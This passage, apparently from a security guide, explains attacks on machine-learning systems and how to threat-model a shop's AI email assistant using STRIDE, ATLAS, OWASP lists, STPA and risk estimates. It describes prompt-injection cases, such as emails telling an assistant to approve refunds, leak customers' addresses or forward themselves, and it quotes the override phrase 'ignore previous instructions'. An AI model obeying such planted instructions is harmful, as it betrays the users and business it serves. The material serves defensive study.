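Poisoning happens during training. An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything or change its answers in a few chosen cases. Suppose 20 of the shop's old emails mention gift cards, and staff sent 18 of them to the fraud queue. An attacker sends 60 innocent questions about gift cards, which staff correctly send to general enquiries. In the next round of training, only 18 of the 80 gift card emails, or 22.5%, are labelled as fraud, and the sorter may start sending gift card scams to general enquiries. Every label is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. Vassilev and colleagues call this *clean-label* poisoning.

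A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker who plants one through training data must also get the trigger into a later input to use it. Attackers can also tamper with a model directly and offer it for download.

### Extracting the model or its training data

In *model extraction*, an attacker tries to copy a model by querying it. Suppose the sorter gives each email an exact fraud score of c + w₁ × (number of times "refund" appears) + w₂ × (number of times "voucher" appears). An email with neither word scores c, one with a single "refund" scores c + w₁, and one with a single "voucher" scores c + w₂, so the attacker can recover the whole model from three emails. If the sorter returns only the name of a queue, the attacker can instead collect many answers and train a new model to imitate them.

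Attackers cannot feasibly extract exact copies of large networks, but Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers recovered part of the final layer of commercial language models using only queries. A good copy saves the attacker the cost of training and makes other attacks easier, because the attacker can inspect the copy's internals (white-box access).

*Model inversion* uses a model's answers to reconstruct the kind of data it learned from. The attacker starts with an arbitrary input and keeps adjusting it to make the model more confident that the input belongs to a chosen class. If each class in a face recognition system is one employee, the result may resemble that employee, but it is a typical example of the class rather than a particular training photograph.

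Language models can leak training data more directly, because they memorise some passages word for word. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists an incident in an appendix in which ChatGPT was asked to repeat one word forever and output memorised text, including real people's email addresses and phone numbers. Extraction generally works better when the attacker already knows part of the text.

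In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself, for instance if the model was trained only on patients with a rare disease. The simplest method relies on the fact that training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the error on a record is unusually low. The usual measure of success is the attacker's advantage:

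advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

If the attacker says "member" for 70 of 100 records that were in the training data and for 50 of 100 that weren't, the advantage is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. An attack with a low advantage can still seriously harm a few people. One that identifies one member in 100 and never mislabels a non-member has an advantage of only 0.01, yet every person it identifies is a member. Researchers therefore also measure how well an attack performs when it mislabels very few non-members.

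### Prompt injection and exhaustion of resources

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, depending on who writes the hostile text. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's user, such as a customer who tells a shop's chat assistant that its refund rules no longer apply. In an indirect attack, someone else plants instructions in material that the system reads while working for its user. For example, if an assistant drafts replies for the shop's staff, the instructions could be in a customer's email or on a courier's web page that the assistant opens to check a delivery. The staff may never see the instructions, which can be in white text on a white background.

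Because a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data, either kind of attacker can write in ordinary language, without access to the weights or knowledge of how the model was trained. These attacks can achieve all the goals in NIST's taxonomy. An email might tell the assistant to approve a refund, include another customer's address in its reply, or refuse to look up any more orders. Researchers have also shown that an email can instruct an assistant to send copies of the same email to everyone in the user's address book.

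Attacks that exhaust computing resources make a model do far more work than its operator planned for. Unlike an ordinary flood of traffic, they may need only a few inputs. The shop's model costs about one cent per email, or $200 a month. If an attacker finds wording that makes the assistant produce 100 times as much text, 2,000 such emails would cost $2,000, ten times the normal monthly bill. An attacker can also act indirectly, for instance by putting an instruction on a web page that tells the model to carry out a long task before answering.

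### What matters if the shop only calls a hosted model

Each attack depends on a certain kind of access, and a system that doesn't give outsiders that access can largely ignore the attack. The last column of the table assumes that the shop sends emails to a provider's model and does no training of its own.

| Attack | Access it needs | Systems that can ignore it | The shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control over an input. Subtle versions also need the weights, many queries or a similar model | Those whose inputs all come from trusted sources | Customers may word emails to reach a faster queue, at little cost to the shop |
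| Data poisoning | Influence over training data, directly or at its source | Those trained only on data that outsiders cannot influence | The provider's problem, until the shop fine-tunes a model on customers' emails |
| Model extraction | Many queries with visible outputs | Those whose model is public or has little value | The provider's problem |
| Model inversion | The weights, or queries that return confidence scores | Those trained on nothing private | The provider's problem |
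| Membership inference | A record to test, and usually queries | Those where being in the training data reveals nothing sensitive | The provider's problem, unless it trains on the shop's emails |
| Direct prompt injection | A conversation with a language model | Those with no language model, or with trusted users only | Serious if customers can chat with the assistant |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control over text that the system will read | Those with no language model, or that read only trusted text | The main concern, because outsiders write every email |
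| Resource exhaustion | The ability to send inputs or plant text | Those that do a fixed amount of work on a limited number of inputs | A higher bill, which limits on length and spending can contain |

"The provider's problem" means the shop can't do much about the attack except choose its provider carefully. If someone has poisoned the hosted model, the shop will still suffer the consequences.

Attackers can also exploit retrieval. If the assistant looks up similar old emails before it drafts a reply, a hostile email in that archive could affect replies to other customers for months, without any retraining. Vassilev and colleagues describe research in which a single planted document steered a system's answers.

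The shop's standing instructions to the model may also leak. In one experiment that the taxonomy cites, a small set of fixed questions extracted more than 60% of such instructions for some combinations of model and dataset. The shop should therefore keep passwords and anything else that would help a fraudster out of the instructions, such as the number of refunds that triggers a manual check.

### Which attacks happen in practice

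Researchers have published thousands of papers on these attacks, mostly about what is possible. To find out what attackers actually do, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident that involved gradients or the carefully optimised inputs described above.

They also examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Their slides give a total of about 9,000 pages, whereas Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a sample of 100 pages meant to evade the detector, the attackers had used old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

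Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by arguing that attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort. In a 2021 competition to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the query counts left out much of the human time the attacks took. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

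The researchers admit they can't prove the claim in their title, because a successful evasion may leave no trace and companies have little reason to publicise one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but cites the same 2023 research as its evidence. It argues more convincingly that outsiders normally can't see such a detector's gradients or send it queries.

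Crude evasion is common. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey later got past the service with wigs and fake driving licences, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

There are also a few documented cases of poisoning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. Spammers have sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and attackers submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, causing that ransomware family to be misclassified. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied. Some other well-known cases are less informative. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out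 that academics carried them out without malice, and that it isn't clear who else would want to.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) anonymously surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, about half of whom had models in production. The survey ran between April and July 2023, and its 43 questions included some about who could see or change each part of a system. From the answers, the researchers worked out how many systems gave outsiders the access that each attack requires.

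| Attack | Systems that gave outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|
| Membership inference | 37.3% |
| Model extraction | 35.3% |
| Black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| Poisoning, through direct access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor, planted through the training data | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | 4.1% |

These figures measure how exposed systems are to attack, not how often they are attacked. They show that every attack the researchers considered is possible against some systems, but that academic papers tend to assume the attacker has too much access. In a review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. At most about 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources, and the largest group took none. The attacks in most papers on model extraction needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, whereas respondents usually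 allowed none, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

The low figures for poisoning and backdoors are less reassuring than they look, because 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned other people's models. An attacker could poison one of those models without access to the respondent's data. The sample also leaned towards Europe and North America, and respondents could only report the access they knew about.

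A bigger limitation for the shop is that the survey didn't cover prompt injection and excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it leaves out most of the shop's risk. The argument about effort still applies, but here it suggests that a practical criminal would try the attack, because prompt injection needs no gradients and hardly any skill.

People are trying indirect prompt injection, mostly without much sophistication. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They confirmed about 12,000 injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Searches of two other sources brought the total to 15,300. Site operators had written about 80% of the injections in the archive, often to detect AI systems or keep them away from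 the site's content. Roughly 1,500 of the 15,300 were attempts to manipulate somebody's reputation.

Google found a similar mixture of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI agents when it scanned the same archive. It saw only a few attempts to steal data, and these were unsophisticated. However, malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported the first case it had seen of an injection used to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

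Both web scans looked for known phrases on public pages, so they would have missed unusual wording and couldn't see private email. Security researchers discovered many of the more alarming cases in private systems. For example, a hidden instruction in a proposed code change could make GitLab's coding assistant send private source code to an attacker. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Microsoft patched another flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and reported that nobody had exploited it.

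*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) concludes that there are still relatively few documented attacks on working AI systems, and that criminals greatly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to attacks optimised against a particular model. The shop should therefore protect its staff accounts at least as carefully as its prompts.

Larger collections of incidents can't show how common each attack is. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 "incidents", but most come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. Those databases also miss many security problems. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security discussions among developers of AI projects, and fewer than 0.1% had an official vulnerability number.

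Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often injections work, in 5,200 trials with 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. An attacker can try more than once, though. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The injections in the experiment were also generic text written for any model that read the page, whereas somebody who wants a $50 refund can read the shop's reply and reword the next email.

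## How is a threat model of an AI system built?

A list of known attacks doesn't tell the shop which of them could reach its order records or its payment system. To find out, the team has to go through its own design piece by piece. Adam Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, divides this work into four questions:

1. What are we working on? The team describes the system, or the part of it that is changing.
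2. What can go wrong? The team lists the threats to it.
3. What are we going to do about it? The team chooses a response to each threat.
4. Did we do a good job? The team reviews the result and the way it worked.

Shostack, a consultant who helped develop threat modelling at Microsoft, refined the wording of these questions between 2006 and 2014 and asks people not to change it. A team that instead asks "What are we building?" may feel obliged to analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. Asking "How are we going to fix it?" would rule out dropping a feature or accepting a risk. Shostack's question "What can go wrong?" needs no security vocabulary, so a support manager can answer it as well as a developer can.

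### Drawing the system

Most teams answer the first question with a data flow diagram, though Shostack finds a whiteboard sketch equally acceptable. The diagram shows outside parties, processes that handle data, stores that hold it, and the flows between them. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a diagram for a small company whose software reads customers' emails and writes market reports. It has 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties.

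The shop's diagram is smaller. Suppose it covers the full assistant, refunds included, and that the shop uses a hosted model. In words, the flows are:

1. A customer's email arrives, and the assistant's program picks it up.
2. The program fetches the customer's order record, plus three similar exchanges from an archive of old emails.
3. The program sends all of this to the hosted model, along with the shop's standing instructions.
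4. The model returns the name of a queue, a draft reply and sometimes a request for a refund.
5. A member of staff approves or edits the draft. The program sends it and saves the exchange in the archive.
6. A separate refund service receives any refund request and passes it to the payment company.
7. The program and the refund service both write to a log.

The team then marks the trust boundaries. One lies between customers and the shop, and another between the shop and the model provider. A third separates the assistant, which hostile text can influence, from the refund service, which moves money.

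The archive also needs a boundary, though it is easy to miss. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) describes a threat model of a healthcare assistant with eight zones, including separate ones for managing the model and for logging. The analysts treated flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumed that flows within a zone were secure. That assumption would fail in the shop, where the archive sits on the shop's own server but customers wrote half of its contents. The program should trust a document from the archive no more than it trusts a new email.

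The model's answer also crosses a boundary on its way back. The program has to treat the answer as untrusted because anything in the input may have influenced it. The program can check that the queue is one of the six and that a refund request concerns an order by the same customer. It should also remove images and links the model has added to a draft. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that some software automatically fetches external resources mentioned in a model's output. A hostile email could make the model put a customer's address in an image URL, and the attacker's server would receive the address as soon as an employee opened the draft.

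### STRIDE

Many teams answer the second question with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Each violates a property that a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it violates | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Somebody forges a customer's email address and asks about an order |
| Tampering | Integrity | Somebody plants misleading text in the archive |
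| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies approving a refund, and the log can't settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of long emails use up the month's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An email makes the assistant order a refund that its sender had no power to order |

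Analysts usually apply STRIDE to one element of the diagram at a time. They consider all six threats for a process, but only tampering, disclosure and denial of service for a store or a flow, and only spoofing and repudiation for an outside party. For the email system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues drew, this comes to 10 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 27 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 166 questions. The researchers kept their analysis manageable by examining only the processes that used AI and the flows in and out of them. In the shop, that shortcut would skip the inside of the refund service, which contains no model but is the last safeguard against an attacker taking money.

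STRIDE has no obvious place for prompt injection, which one analyst might call tampering with the model's input and another might call elevation of privilege. The label hardly matters as long as somebody writes the threat down, but an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to think of it when they read the word "tampering".

### Three AI versions of STRIDE

Researchers have adapted STRIDE to AI in several ways, and two of the results are confusingly both called STRIDE-AI.

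The older one comes from *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022). It starts from the assets worth protecting, which in a machine learning project include raw data, labels, training settings and the trained model. For each asset, the team asks how it could fail, then works out which security property the failure would violate and which STRIDE threat corresponds to it. The method also redefines some properties. For example, a model counts as available only if its outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise, so an attack that leaves a model running but useless is a denial of service.

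Mauri and Damiani applied threat modelling to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Attackers could corrupt the training data by inserting false sensor readings or by changing the labels on real ones. Devices at the plants sign every reading, so the analysts could rule out false readings. However, the company adds the labels afterwards, so the signatures don't protect them, and a team could easily have missed this by assuming that signing the data prevented both attacks.

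This method suits organisations that train their own models. It would help the shop less, because its detailed lists of assets include neither prompts nor retrieved documents. Newer methods cover these assets. For example, ThreatFinderAI, one of the tools that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe, shows prompts and pre-trained models as separate assets on the diagram.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories but redefines them for AI systems. Spoofing becomes the imitation of a trusted model's interface to collect people's prompts, and tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models. Repudiation becomes the loss of records that would connect an output to its source. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, denial of service becomes the exhaustion of computing resources, and elevation of privilege becomes getting around a model's safety training.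 Analysts look for these threats at "probabilistic trust boundaries". The paper doesn't define this term, but it presumably means places where protection depends on a model behaving as expected.

The new meanings are useful alongside the original ones but shouldn't replace them. If a reply to one customer contains another's address, the address probably came from the order records, not from the training data through model inversion. A team that used only the new meanings could overlook this kind of data breach, which is the one the shop has most reason to worry about.

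*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original six threats and adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and poisoned memory. It also automates the analysis. Three models that can read images each list the threats they find in a diagram of the system, and a language model merges the lists. The researchers fine-tuned the image models on about 1,200 artificially generated diagrams with the threats already marked. Good results on similar diagrams would be little evidence that the method works on real systems. The method also can't find threats to a component missing from the diagram, such as an archive that the developers forgot to mention.

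The extra letter is probably the easiest of these changes for the shop to adopt. The shop can apply ordinary STRIDE to the whole diagram and, wherever a model reads or writes something, also ask who could have influenced the text and what the output could trigger.

### What the catalogues add

Instead of thinking of every attack themselves, teams can use ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point) and technique (how they try to achieve it), and also lists mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one recent phase of work contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with new coverage of agents.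 ATLAS is now released monthly, and a filter separates emerging techniques from mature ones, so a small team can avoid starting with attacks that have been demonstrated only in laboratories.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes shorter lists. In August, OWASP (2026) released its current list for applications that use language models. Its list for agents dates from December 2025.

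| | Language-model applications, 2026 | Agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or freedom than the task needs) | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Supply chain |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
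| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (leaked instructions and other concealed input) | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index behind retrieval) | Exploitation of people's trust in agents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Invicti explains that the 2026 list covers the model as a component of an application, whereas the list for agents covers it as an actor with tools and memory. The shop needs only the first list while the assistant sorts emails and drafts replies. Once the assistant can order refunds, both lists apply.

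The ranking for applications gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and a quarter to recorded incidents, and the two sometimes differ sharply. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if companies didn't report injections against their private assistants. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. The shop therefore has good reason to plan for a draft that presents a made-up returns policy as fact, even though no attacker is involved.

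Researchers at KU Leuven created LINDDUN to model privacy threats. Its letters stand for linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. A system can create these problems while working as its owner intended, for instance by linking a customer's complaints over ten years into a profile that the customer doesn't know about. LINDDUN treats non-repudiation as a threat, although STRIDE treats it as a property worth protecting. The shop wants a log that proves who asked for a refund, but a customer who mentioned an illness in an email might not want permanent proof of what they wrote. The shop could keep the record of each refund decision for several years and delete the text of the emails after 90 days.

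No catalogue covers every threat. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a study of the same healthcare assistant, combines ATLAS, an OWASP list and ordinary threats to infrastructure. It groups the threats into three families: conventional attacks on the platform, attacks on the model, and manipulation through conversation.

### Harm without an attacker

STRIDE and ATLAS are about attackers, but software can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for agents, because many of their risks come from interactions between components and not from a flaw in any one of them. Nancy Leveson at MIT developed the method for safety engineering, and it has four steps:

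1. Name the losses to prevent, such as lost money, and the hazards that lead to them, such as paying a refund without a valid claim.
2. Draw who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. In the shop, the manager sets the refund policy, staff supervise the assistant, and the assistant sends commands to the refund service, which returns confirmations.
3. For each command, look for circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
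4. Work out how those circumstances could arise.

A command can be unsafe in four ways, and all four apply to "pay this refund". The assistant may fail to give the command when a customer has a valid claim, give it for an order that staff have already refunded, or give it too early, before a returned parcel arrives. The command may also stop too soon, as when a batch of refunds for a recalled phone charger ends halfway down the list.

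Suppose the payment company pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost. The assistant receives no confirmation, tries again, and the customer gets the money twice. Every component has done what its developers intended, and an analyst going through the six STRIDE threats might well miss the problem. The refund service can prevent it by giving every claim a number and never paying twice for the same number.

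Analysts can use STPA-Sec, a security extension of STPA, to work out how somebody could cause the same unsafe command on purpose. For example, a customer could write, "My refund never arrived, please send it again." The claim number prevents the unsafe command in this case too.

STPA takes more effort than going through a checklist, because the team has to describe how managers and staff make decisions as well as how the software works. The shop could reasonably reserve it for refunds and use STRIDE for everything else.

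### The shop's threats and protections

The table combines the results. Each threat has one owner, who makes sure that the protection exists and keeps working.

| Threat | Entry point | Consequence | Protection | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email persuades the assistant to order an undeserved refund | Inbox | Up to $50 a time, many times over | The refund service checks the order, the courier's record and past refunds, and limits the daily total | Payments developer |
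| Somebody forges a customer's address to get order details | Inbox | A data breach | The program sends order details only to the address on the order, never to a different reply address | Support-software developer |
| Hostile text in the archive steers later replies | Archive | Bad advice to other customers for months | The archive keeps only the replies that staff approved, without the customers' emails | Support manager |
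| The model provider suffers a breach | Flow to the provider | Exposure of many customers' details | The program removes names and addresses first, and the contract limits how long the provider keeps data | Privacy lead |
| Nobody can establish why a refund went out | Log | Unresolved disputes and undetected fraud | The log records the request, the checks and any approval, and the assistant can't edit it | Operations manager |
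| Long or numerous emails exhaust the budget | Inbox | A large bill and slow replies | Limits on length and spending, with written rules as a backup for sorting | Operations manager |
| A draft invents a returns policy | Model's output | Angry customers, or promises the shop must honour | Code inserts the approved policy text, and staff check the draft | Support manager |
| A lost confirmation leads to a second refund | Link to the payment company | The shop pays twice | One payment per claim number | Payments developer |

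Shostack lists four possible responses to a risk. Most of the protections above *mitigate* a threat, meaning they make it less likely or less harmful. The shop could also *eliminate* a threat by dropping the feature behind it, for instance by not letting the assistant order refunds. It could *transfer* some of the cost of a breach to an insurer, or *accept* that a few emails will go to the wrong queue.

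The risk that remains after these steps is the residual risk, and a manager with the authority to accept it should do so in writing. A record of rejected ideas is also useful. If the shop decides not to collect photographs of customers' identity documents because they would be a burden to protect, a note of the reason may stop somebody from proposing it again.

### An attack tree

The table lists each threat separately, but an attacker who wants money will use whichever route is easiest. An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it. The dollar figures here are illustrative estimates of the time and money the attacker needs for each step.

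- Get a refund that the shop doesn't owe, by any one of these routes:
  - Make the assistant order it, which takes both of these steps:
    - Get hostile text to the model: $2
    - Get the request past the refund service: $0 without checks, $500 with them
  - Lie about a real order, with an edited photograph of a broken mug: $5
  - Take over a staff account through phishing: $200

An attacker pays for every step of a route, but can take the cheapest option where there is a choice. Without checks in the refund service, manipulating the assistant costs $2 + $0 = $2 and is the cheapest route. With checks, it costs $502, but the attacker can still reach the goal for $5 by lying about the mug.

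At that point, a better filter for hostile emails would do almost nothing to reduce refund fraud. The shop should look next at false claims, a problem it had long before it considered AI. But it should also consider how easily each attack can be repeated, not just the cost per refund. A false claim requires a real order each time, while a script could send the assistant thousands of hostile emails, so there is good reason to build the checks in the refund service first.

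### Which threats come first?

Few teams can deal with every threat at once, so they commonly set priorities by scoring each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplying the two scores. On the scale that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz propose, a likelihood of 1 means an attack needs significant resources and has no public tools, and 5 means almost anyone could carry it out with automated tools. Impact ranges from a negligible loss of quality to a catastrophe, such as a leak of personal data. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and anything lower is low.

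Scoring threats this way is quick and gives people with different jobs something to discuss. But the likelihood scale measures how easy an attack is, so it has no sensible value for a lost confirmation. The impact scale also appears to give a leak of one address the same score, 5, as a leak of the entire customer list.

The scores can also hide how much a protection achieves. When Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz attacked a test chatbot with 50 hostile prompts, repeated three times, their protections cut the success rate by about four-fifths, from 80% to 15%. In their scoring, the likelihood fell from 4 to 2, so the risk score only halved, from 20 to 10.

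Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, an older system that averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The three threats they rated for the solar power system scored 4.0, 4.4 and 5.2. All three count as "medium", which is little help in deciding which to address first. They warn that such ratings are subjective and suitable only for a quick preliminary assessment.

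In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a more fundamental criticism of risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood and impact categories like the one above. He showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, and can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose a likelihood of 2 means a 1–10% chance a year, a likelihood of 3 means 10–50%, and an impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000.

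| | Chance a year | Loss | Score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 11% | $11,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $1,210 |
| Threat B | 9% | $90,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 | $8,100 |

A team working down the scores would deal with threat A first, although threat B costs nearly seven times as much on average. Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Security teams often face this combination, with minor incidents every day and, rarely, a ruinous breach.

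The alternative is to estimate losses directly. Suppose lost confirmations cause 40 duplicate refunds a month at $30 each, or $14,400 a year. If a developer can add claim numbers for $1,000, the work pays for itself within a month, and the shop needs no further analysis.

A breach at the model provider is harder to estimate. The shop might put the chance at 0.5–3% a year and the cost at $50,000–$400,000, which gives an expected loss of $250 to $12,000 a year. If removing names and addresses would prevent 80% of that loss, it would save $200 to $9,600 a year. The work costs $3,000, which could be much more or much less than it saves, so the shop would do well to narrow the range before deciding, perhaps by asking an insurer.

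An average can also be misleading. The shop can survive $14,400 of duplicate refunds, but a $400,000 breach might close it. Some teams therefore simulate thousands of possible years, using values drawn from the estimated ranges, and count how many include a loss the business couldn't survive.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, especially for new kinds of attack, so any estimate is partly a guess. A likelihood score of 2 is also a guess, and a colleague can argue with "0.5–3% a year" much more easily. A matrix is good enough for separating obviously serious threats from obviously trivial ones. Probability estimates are worth the extra work where the ranking would change what the shop spends.

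### Did we do a good job?

The team can answer part of the fourth question by comparing the diagram with the running system, confirming that every threat has an owner, and testing the protections by sending hostile emails and trying to claim the same refund twice. Shostack also suggests asking participants whether they would do threat modelling again and recommend it to colleagues. Someone who would repeat it but not recommend it may have found a fault in the process that the team can fix.

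Some of Shostack's colleagues prefer to ask "Did we do a good enough job?", which is easier on beginners. Shostack accepts that this can help but thinks it distracts from long-term improvement. Over a year or two, a team can see whether it has fewer late redesigns and whether outside testers find fewer serious problems. Even a careful analysis will be incomplete, and Mauri and Damiani consider it infeasible to list every failure mode of a machine learning system at the first attempt.

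A threat model also goes out of date. The shop should reopen it when:

- the shop or its provider changes the model, or somebody rewrites the standing instructions
- the assistant gets a new tool, a wider permission or another source of documents
- the assistant starts accepting a new kind of input, such as photographs, which can contain hidden instructions
- staff stop approving something that they used to approve
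- the shop starts training a model on customers' emails
- new people can reach the assistant, for example through a chat window on the website
- a supplier changes its terms or moves the data
- the number of emails or the refund limit rises enough to change the estimated losses
- an incident, a near miss or a newly published attack contradicts something the team assumed.

Permissions need particular attention because they can become dangerous even when nobody edits them. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical company whose agent sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its access. An attacker who compromises that component exploits authorisation decisions that the agent made earlier and never rechecked, then reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The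 agencies recommend verifying identity and permissions at every request.

The team can reopen the threat model without starting again. If the shop lets customers attach photographs of broken mugs, the team can add one flow to the diagram, go through the threats to that flow and to the program that reads it, and revise the branch of the attack tree about false claims. The job stays small because the answer to Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", is just the photographs.

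## How well do threat modelling methods find the real threats?

The shop's threat model lists eight threats, but the team can't tell from the list whether it has found most of the threats or only a third of them. The list can be wrong in two ways. It may include threats that couldn't happen in this system, or it may leave out some that could. Researchers measure these errors with two ratios:

precision = correct threats listed ÷ all threats listed

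recall = correct threats listed ÷ all threats that exist

If a team lists eight threats, all of them possible, and overlooks another eight, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. Precision is fairly easy to check, because somebody can examine each threat on the list. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on how many threats exist, which is what the team was trying to find out. Anyone measuring recall has to use a substitute for that number, and the result depends heavily on which substitute they choose.

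### How STRIDE performs

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured both ratios for STRIDE, the list of six kinds of threat that the shop used. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science worked in teams of three to five on a system for publishing online newspapers. Each team drew a data flow diagram and went through the catalogue of threats in the STRIDE handbook. The researchers decided which items in the catalogue applied to the system, then marked the teams' reports against them.

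| | First two years (10 teams) | Third year (4 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| System | No security controls yet | Login and access controls added |
| Correct threats per person-hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |

Most of the threats the students listed were correct, but they missed about two-thirds of the threats they could have listed. They identified 1.8 threats an hour, or half that if the time they spent writing up each threat is included.

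Teams also varied widely around these averages. In the first two years, one team found 53 applicable threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The researchers found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it identified. Students generally rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that found it harder to identify threats tended to identify more of them.

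In the recall figures, "all threats that exist" means the applicable items in STRIDE's own catalogue. The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it matched one of those items, so if a team had noticed a real danger outside the catalogue, they would have marked it wrong.

Teams also score low partly because a full analysis would take too long. Checking every element of a diagram against the catalogue would have produced 214 threats on average. At the students' pace, a single analyst would have needed up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest. The teams sensibly gave one example of each threat instead of repeating it for every similar data flow, and the researchers allowed for this when they counted omissions.

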